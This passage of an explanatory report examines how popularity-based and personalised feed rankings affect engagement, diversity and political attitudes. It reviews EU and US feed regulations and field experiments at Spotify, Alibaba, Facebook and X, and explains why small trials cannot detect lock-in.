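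TikTok does use plain popularity when it has no information about a person. According to the 2020 post, new users who don't select any interests start with a general feed of popular videos. TikTok then begins to personalise the feed using their first likes and views.

### Feeds without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests, behaviour or location. Under Article 27, users must be able to switch easily between the available options from the part of the service where the ranking appears.

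Article 38 doesn't prescribe what the platform should show instead. A platform can rank posts by total likes, since the total doesn't depend on who is viewing the list, or order them by time. When the rules took effect in August 2023, TikTok announced that its For You feed without personalisation would show videos popular in the user's area and around the world. Meta gave users the option to see Reels and Stories only from accounts they follow, with the newest first.

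Among large platforms, TikTok's popular feed comes closest to ω = 1. In Davidson and Ye's simulations at ω = 1, everyone uses the popularity ranking, so all the likes come from people who saw what it recommended. On TikTok, however, popular videos can collect most of their likes from people who still have personalisation on. The popular feed then largely reflects what the personal recommender has already promoted, which should protect it from the model's kind of lock-in as long as few people use it. Regional lists also divide the single pool of likes into several smaller ones.

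The courts have so far dealt more with whether users can really choose these feeds than with what the feeds contain. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but switched users back to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another section. The court ordered Meta to preserve the user's choice and make the option easier to reach. Meta said it would appeal. A month later, the EU's General Court dismissed Amazon's challenge to its status as a very large platform, which left Amazon subject to Article 38 as well.

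In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act. It objected to TikTok's highly personalised recommender, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. A popularity feed would address only the personalisation, since users could still scroll endlessly through popular videos.

### American laws on feeds for minors

Some US states go further than the EU and restrict personalised feeds for minors by default. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, forbids platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. An addictive feed is one that selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow.

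In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the law's main restrictions on feeds, but it blocked a separate rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. California could therefore restrict the personal ranking but not the visible like count. In the Music Lab experiments, showing popularity counts was enough to make people follow each other's choices. The law initially covers users the platform knows to be minors, and from 1 January 2027 platforms must take steps to establish users' ages.

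New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, defines addictive feeds in much the same way and requires parental consent for them. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. The attorney general published draft rules in September 2025.

Neither definition covers a list that ranks posts by everyone's likes and shows all users the same order, because it uses no information about the individual. A platform could comply by setting ω to 1 for minors. A list of what is popular nearby is a less certain case, because it uses the location of the user's device. Lawmakers mostly had chronological feeds in mind as the alternative, but a platform that wants to keep teenagers watching has an obvious reason to show them popular videos instead of recent ones.

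Platforms may also change their feeds for minors through settlements. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, report that Meta, facing the attorneys general of almost all the states, agreed to new features and settings for teenagers. They see this as evidence that feeds are easier to change than the companies have claimed. They also present MySky, a tool that lets users of the social network Bluesky see how their feed works and adjust it.

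## Field experiments that changed the mix

Spotify and Alibaba have run large experiments in which some customers got personalized recommendations and others didn't. These experiments come closest to testing the two ends of the ω scale. Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X changed feeds in ways that correspond less closely to ω, but they also measured political attitudes.

### Popular and personal podcasts

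Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, report an experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, the subscribers saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For about half, a neural network chose the ten using their music listening and demographic details. The rest saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

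| | Popular list | Personal list |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | 0.077 | 0.099 |
| Difference between listeners in the categories they played | 0.710 | 0.753 |
| Gini coefficient of streams, top 1,000 podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 |

Personal lists produced 29% more podcast streams than popular lists did. The whole gain came from people who wouldn't otherwise have tried a podcast. The number of listeners rose by 36%, while people who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

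Each listener's choices became narrower. Holtz and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if all of a person's streams belong to one category, such as comedy or true crime, and rises as the streams spread over more categories. Among people who streamed something, entropy was 11.5% lower with personal lists. The personal lists had drawn in extra listeners who may have had different habits, but entropy also fell in a separate estimate for people who would have listened under either list.

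Popular lists gave each listener more variety but made the audience as a whole more alike, with more of the streams going to a few podcasts. In PP-Rec's offline tests, popular stories also widened each reader's list. The simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues seem to conflict with the podcast result, since personalised recommenders usually made Amazon sales more concentrated. The results probably differ because Barlacchi and colleagues compared recommendations with people's unaided choices, whereas Spotify compared them with a bestseller list, which is more concentrated to begin with.

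Holtz and colleagues cite Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), who found in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* that users with more varied listening were less likely to leave the service. If variety itself keeps people subscribed, extra streams that come with narrower listening could be worth less to Spotify than they seem.

The experiment compares an ω close to 0 with one close to 1. Spotify divided users into roughly 200 groups by gender, age group and country, and each group had its own popular list. A single list for everyone would probably have concentrated streams further. More importantly, Spotify set both kinds of list before the experiment and never updated them, so a podcast that gained listeners didn't move up. The results therefore measure how people respond to popular suggestions without that feedback loop.

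The differences between the groups shrank quickly or disappeared after the experiment, once both groups saw the same suggestions again. Two weeks of personalized suggestions apparently didn't change what people looked for later.

### Shopping without personal data

Alibaba's experiment removed personal data from the recommendations on its home page. Tianshu Sun, a professor at the business school CKGSB, ran it with Alibaba and Zhejiang University on about 550,000 customers (CKGSB, 2024). According to USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, the system used demographics, past browsing, clicks and purchases, and product and merchant data for half of the customers. For the other half, it used only the product and merchant data.

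Customers without personalisation clicked on recommended products 75% less often. They also browsed and bought less, and the products the system recommended to them were significantly more concentrated.

This is a much larger loss than Spotify's. Even on the home screen, where the podcast row appeared, Spotify's popular lists produced only about 36% fewer streams than the personal ones. Part of the difference may be that Spotify's popular lists still used age, gender and country, which Alibaba withheld. Shopping also depends heavily on what a person needs at the moment, and yesterday's search for a pushchair is a much stronger hint than a taste for jazz.

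Withholding personal data removes the personal score but doesn't set ω to 1, because a ranking based on product and merchant data can use prices, descriptions and sellers' records as well as recent popularity. The customers in the experiment were a tiny part of Alibaba's market, so the sales figures used for their recommendations came mostly from people who still received personalized recommendations.

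### Netflix and a news site

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* uses a statistical model of viewers' choices to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its current recommender. A popularity-based algorithm would cut engagement by 12% and make viewing less diverse, while matrix factorisation would cut engagement by 4%. Personal recommendations helped titles of middling popularity most, perhaps because viewers find the hits anyway. Netflix didn't make either switch, but the researchers checked their model against a smaller randomised experiment that altered recommendations.

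A news site compared an algorithm with human editors in one slot of its home page. *The Editor and the Algorithm* reports that the algorithm got about 4% more clicks on average, but the result depended on how much data it had on the reader. With little personal data, it relied on what other people were currently reading and got fewer clicks than the editors. For readers with 50 previous visits, it got 18.5% more clicks than the editors.

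Popularity is therefore a weaker fallback for new readers than it seems when compared only with a personal score based on little data. An editor can judge that a story matters before anyone has clicked on it. The site didn't randomise how much history each reader had, so other differences between new and regular readers could also have affected the comparison.

### Experiments on social media feeds

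Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and outside academics ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes two of them, both led by Princeton's Andrew Guess. One removed reshared posts. The other, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), put the newest posts first. Another of the experiments, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics.

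Two later experiments on X didn't need the platform's cooperation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and reordered people's feeds as they browsed.

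| Change to the feed | Participants | Length | How it differs from changing ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshared posts removed | Facebook, about 23,000 | Three months, 2020 | Also removes friends' choices |
| Newest posts first | Facebook, about 23,000; Instagram, about 21,000 | October to December 2020 | Removes both the personal and the popularity part |
| A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | Facebook, 23,377 | About three months, 2020 | Weakens political fit, not fit in general |
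| Algorithm switched on or off | X, 4,965 | Seven weeks, 2023 | Adds or removes both parts, along with posts from strangers |
| Hostile political posts moved up or down | X, 1,256 | Ten days, 2024 | Changes the content, not the role of popularity |

Removing reshares looks most like a test of virality, because resharing spreads a post beyond its author's followers. It also removed a personal signal, since a friend had picked out each reshared post. Facebook still ranked the remaining posts by predicted reactions, so a post that thousands of people liked could still rise.

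A chronological feed doesn't score posts. Any change in what people see or do after switching to one could come from losing personal ranking, losing popularity as a ranking signal, or showing new posts first. The accounts a user follows still shape the feed, and those that post often take up more of it.

### What people saw

Removing reshares greatly reduced the amount of political news in people's feeds, including news from untrustworthy sources, Princeton SPIA reports. It also cut the share of posts from friends by 10 percentage points, while the share from groups rose by 8 points and the share from pages by 2, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

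The table gives Iyer's figures for the political leaning of the sources in people's Facebook feeds. A dash marks a figure that Iyer doesn't give.

| Sources | Normal feed | No reshares | Newest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 51.1% | 48.1% |
| Moderate | 22.6% | 26.2% | – |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 19.7% | 18.7% |

Both changes reduced posts from each political side, so neither simply replaced like-minded posts with opposing ones. The chronological feed on Facebook also cut uncivil content by almost half, but increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. A ranking algorithm can evidently reduce some kinds of bad content while increasing others.

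Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed on X, along with the number of likes on each post. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. (The paper calls this an increase of 480%, but 4.8 is roughly the ratio of the two averages.) A few posts with very many likes dominate these averages. The medians, 933 and 40 likes, differ by an even larger ratio.

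X's algorithm therefore showed people posts that were far more popular than those they would have seen otherwise. Ranking by predicted reactions can do this without an explicit popularity term. The algorithm also draws on accounts the user doesn't follow, which may have more followers. The newest posts have had the least time to collect likes, so part of the gap in popularity comes from their age.

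The algorithm also changed the kind of content in the feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 27% in the chronological one. Entertainment accounts supplied 52%, compared with 42%, and conservative posts made up 17%, compared with 15%.

### How much people used the feeds

Facebook users whose feeds had no reshares clicked and reacted less. Iyer reports that participants with normal feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user, and participants without reshares in their feeds spent 64% more. Time on Facebook was therefore about 5% lower without reshares, a small drop for a change that removed an entire category of posts.

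Chronological feeds substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram and how active they were there. Iyer reports that time fell by 73%, but this is probably a misreading, since 73% is also how much more than average the comparison group used Facebook. People with chronological feeds spent some of the lost time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

Switching X users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised an index of their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of the users who were switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, though this wasn't quite statistically significant.

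All of these results show that the platforms' own rankings hold people's attention better than a chronological list. Unlike the Spotify experiment, none of them separates the contribution of popularity from that of personal fit.

### What people believed

The Facebook and Instagram experiments found no significant change in political polarisation or in the other main attitudes they measured. The study of like-minded sources found no significant change on eight measures, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. Removing reshares made participants less well informed about the news, which Guess attributes to more reshared content coming from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. The loss was clear among the participants but, according to Iyer's summary, not after they were weighted to represent Facebook users in general.

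Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithmic feed shifted users' political opinions, but they found no comparable effect from switching it off. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became more conservative on several current issues. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among the 3,759 people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off moved the index by only 0.02. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, this larger group should have shown it clearly.

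The researchers think the asymmetry arose because the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. About 12% of the people newly assigned to it followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following such accounts after the algorithm is switched off, so their chronological feeds continue to show similar posts. This could also explain why attitudes didn't change on Facebook and Instagram, where the experiments only switched the algorithm off. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently to an algorithmic one. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but differences in personality could still contribute.

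Affective polarisation didn't change in either direction on X. Participants moved towards one side without growing more hostile to the other, so a study that measured only polarisation would have found no effect. Davidson and Ye's measure would also miss this kind of shift.

The X result also gives a rough idea of how fast opinions move. The average change after seven weeks on the feed, 0.12 standard deviations, would be about 0.05 on the opinion scale in Davidson and Ye's neutral population. In their model, a single neutral item moves a user at 0.6 by more than that, even in the version with slow-changing opinions (0.06). This suggests that the model's opinions respond much too strongly to each item, although the comparison is loose because most posts on X have nothing to do with the survey questions and individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

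Changing how a feed is ranked can affect hostility between parties when the change targets that hostility directly. Piccardi and colleagues altered affective polarisation in ten days by moving hostile posts up or down. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. It found significant effects on three of its ten main outcomes: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time. Neither experiment varied popularity, but both are evidence against concluding from the Facebook results that the order of a feed can't affect attitudes.

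### Why a small trial can't reveal lock-in

All of these experiments assigned individual users to different feeds while the rest of the platform stayed the same. This is a serious problem for testing virality, because the virality share depends on everyone's likes.

The earlier calculation with 11 equally likeable items shows how much a small trial would miss. Suppose that a platform gives a fraction q of its users a virality weight of ω and everyone else a weight of 0, and counts all their likes together. The untreated users spread their likes evenly over the items. An item's lead in the shared count is therefore only q times its lead in the treated users' feeds, and the condition for lock-in becomes

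α · q · ω ≥ 4.69

If a share q of users is treated with weight ω, they get the feeds that everyone would get at a weight of q × ω. When 1% of users have ω = 1, their feeds look like those of a platform with ω = 0.01, and each item gets an equal share of recommendations. When all users have ω = 1, one item can take 99% of recommendations. With α = 7, lock-in is impossible unless at least 67% of users get the popularity ranking. One item could therefore take over as soon as the platform extended the change to everyone, even if there was no sign of this in a trial on 1% of users.

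The true threshold would be different, because real items differ in appeal and users don't spread their likes evenly even without a popularity ranking, but the dilution would remain.

A trial in the opposite direction has a similar limit. If a platform has already locked in on an item and sets ω to 0 for 1% of users, those users will see more variety. The other 99% will keep the item on top, so the trial can't show whether the lock-in would end if everyone switched.

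Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that adding up effects on individuals doesn't give the effect on a society. One example is a Facebook experiment that showed people which of their friends had voted. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends of the people who saw the message, so comparing treated and untreated individuals would have missed most of the effect.

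Interaction between the groups also makes the comparison less reliable. In the 2020 experiments, people with chronological feeds had friends who still had algorithmic feeds, and the algorithm influenced what those friends saw and posted. This probably makes the measured effects too small, although feedback can also dampen or reverse an effect.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue that experiments that switch off an algorithm after years of use can miss effects it has already had. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would lose hardly any of their skill, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Their argument predicts the asymmetry on X. This asymmetry resembles lock-in because the outcome depends on history, but the effect is preserved by each user's own list of followed accounts rather than by a shared count of likes.

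### Changing the whole platform

Changing everyone's feed leaves no clean control group, and a before-and-after comparison also picks up the effects of elections, news and changes in who uses the platform. Germano and colleagues had this problem when studying Facebook's 2018 update, because the Italian election came soon after it. A randomised trial on a few thousand people addresses a narrower question, but other events that month don't confound its result.

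Simulations fitted to real data offer a partial solution. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) modelled Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022, using retweets of politicians and news outlets. One part of their model determines which posts each user sees, and the other determines which of those the user retweets. This separation let them simulate replacing the recommender with a chronological feed for any fraction of users.

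When Pisani and colleagues simulated giving everyone the chronological feed, users spread their retweets over more accounts, and the audiences of different groups of accounts overlapped more. Both changes appeared in every month they simulated, while engagement fell modestly. These are properties of the whole network, so the Facebook experiments could have missed such changes even if they had occurred there. Simulated measures to help users recognise misinformation left the division between audiences almost unchanged.

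The model can't test for lock-in, though, because it starts each month from what users actually did the month before, so a lead can't build up over time. In the model, users also never retweet an account they didn't retweet the previous month, so a popular account can't win new followers. Outside events can also interfere with the results. The model described users' behaviour better than repeating the previous month's retweets did in every month except March 2020, when COVID-19 reached Italy.

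A platform could also randomise whole groups of users with few connections between them, such as regions, and give each group its own count of likes. Music Lab's separate worlds and the 24 rankings of D'Ignazi and colleagues did this on a small scale. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend using larger units of analysis and recruiting connected parts of a network together. Each group supplies only one observation, so a platform would need many groups. Posts and people also move between groups, and a group that is too small may not behave like a platform with millions of users.

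### Changing the weight in steps

None of these experiments varied a popularity weight in steps. Spotify's comes closest to testing ω, but it compared only the two ends of the scale. It therefore can't show whether there is a threshold between them, such as the one at about 0.5 in Davidson and Ye's simulations, or whether a mixture works better than either end, as it did in PP-Rec's offline tests.

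A better test would give separate groups of users different popularity weights, such as 0, 0.2 and 0.4, with several groups at each weight and a live count of likes in each group. It should then lower the weights, because a feed that locked in at a high weight may stay locked in at a lower weight where other groups still have varied feeds. Two groups with the same weight and different feeds would be direct evidence of lock-in.
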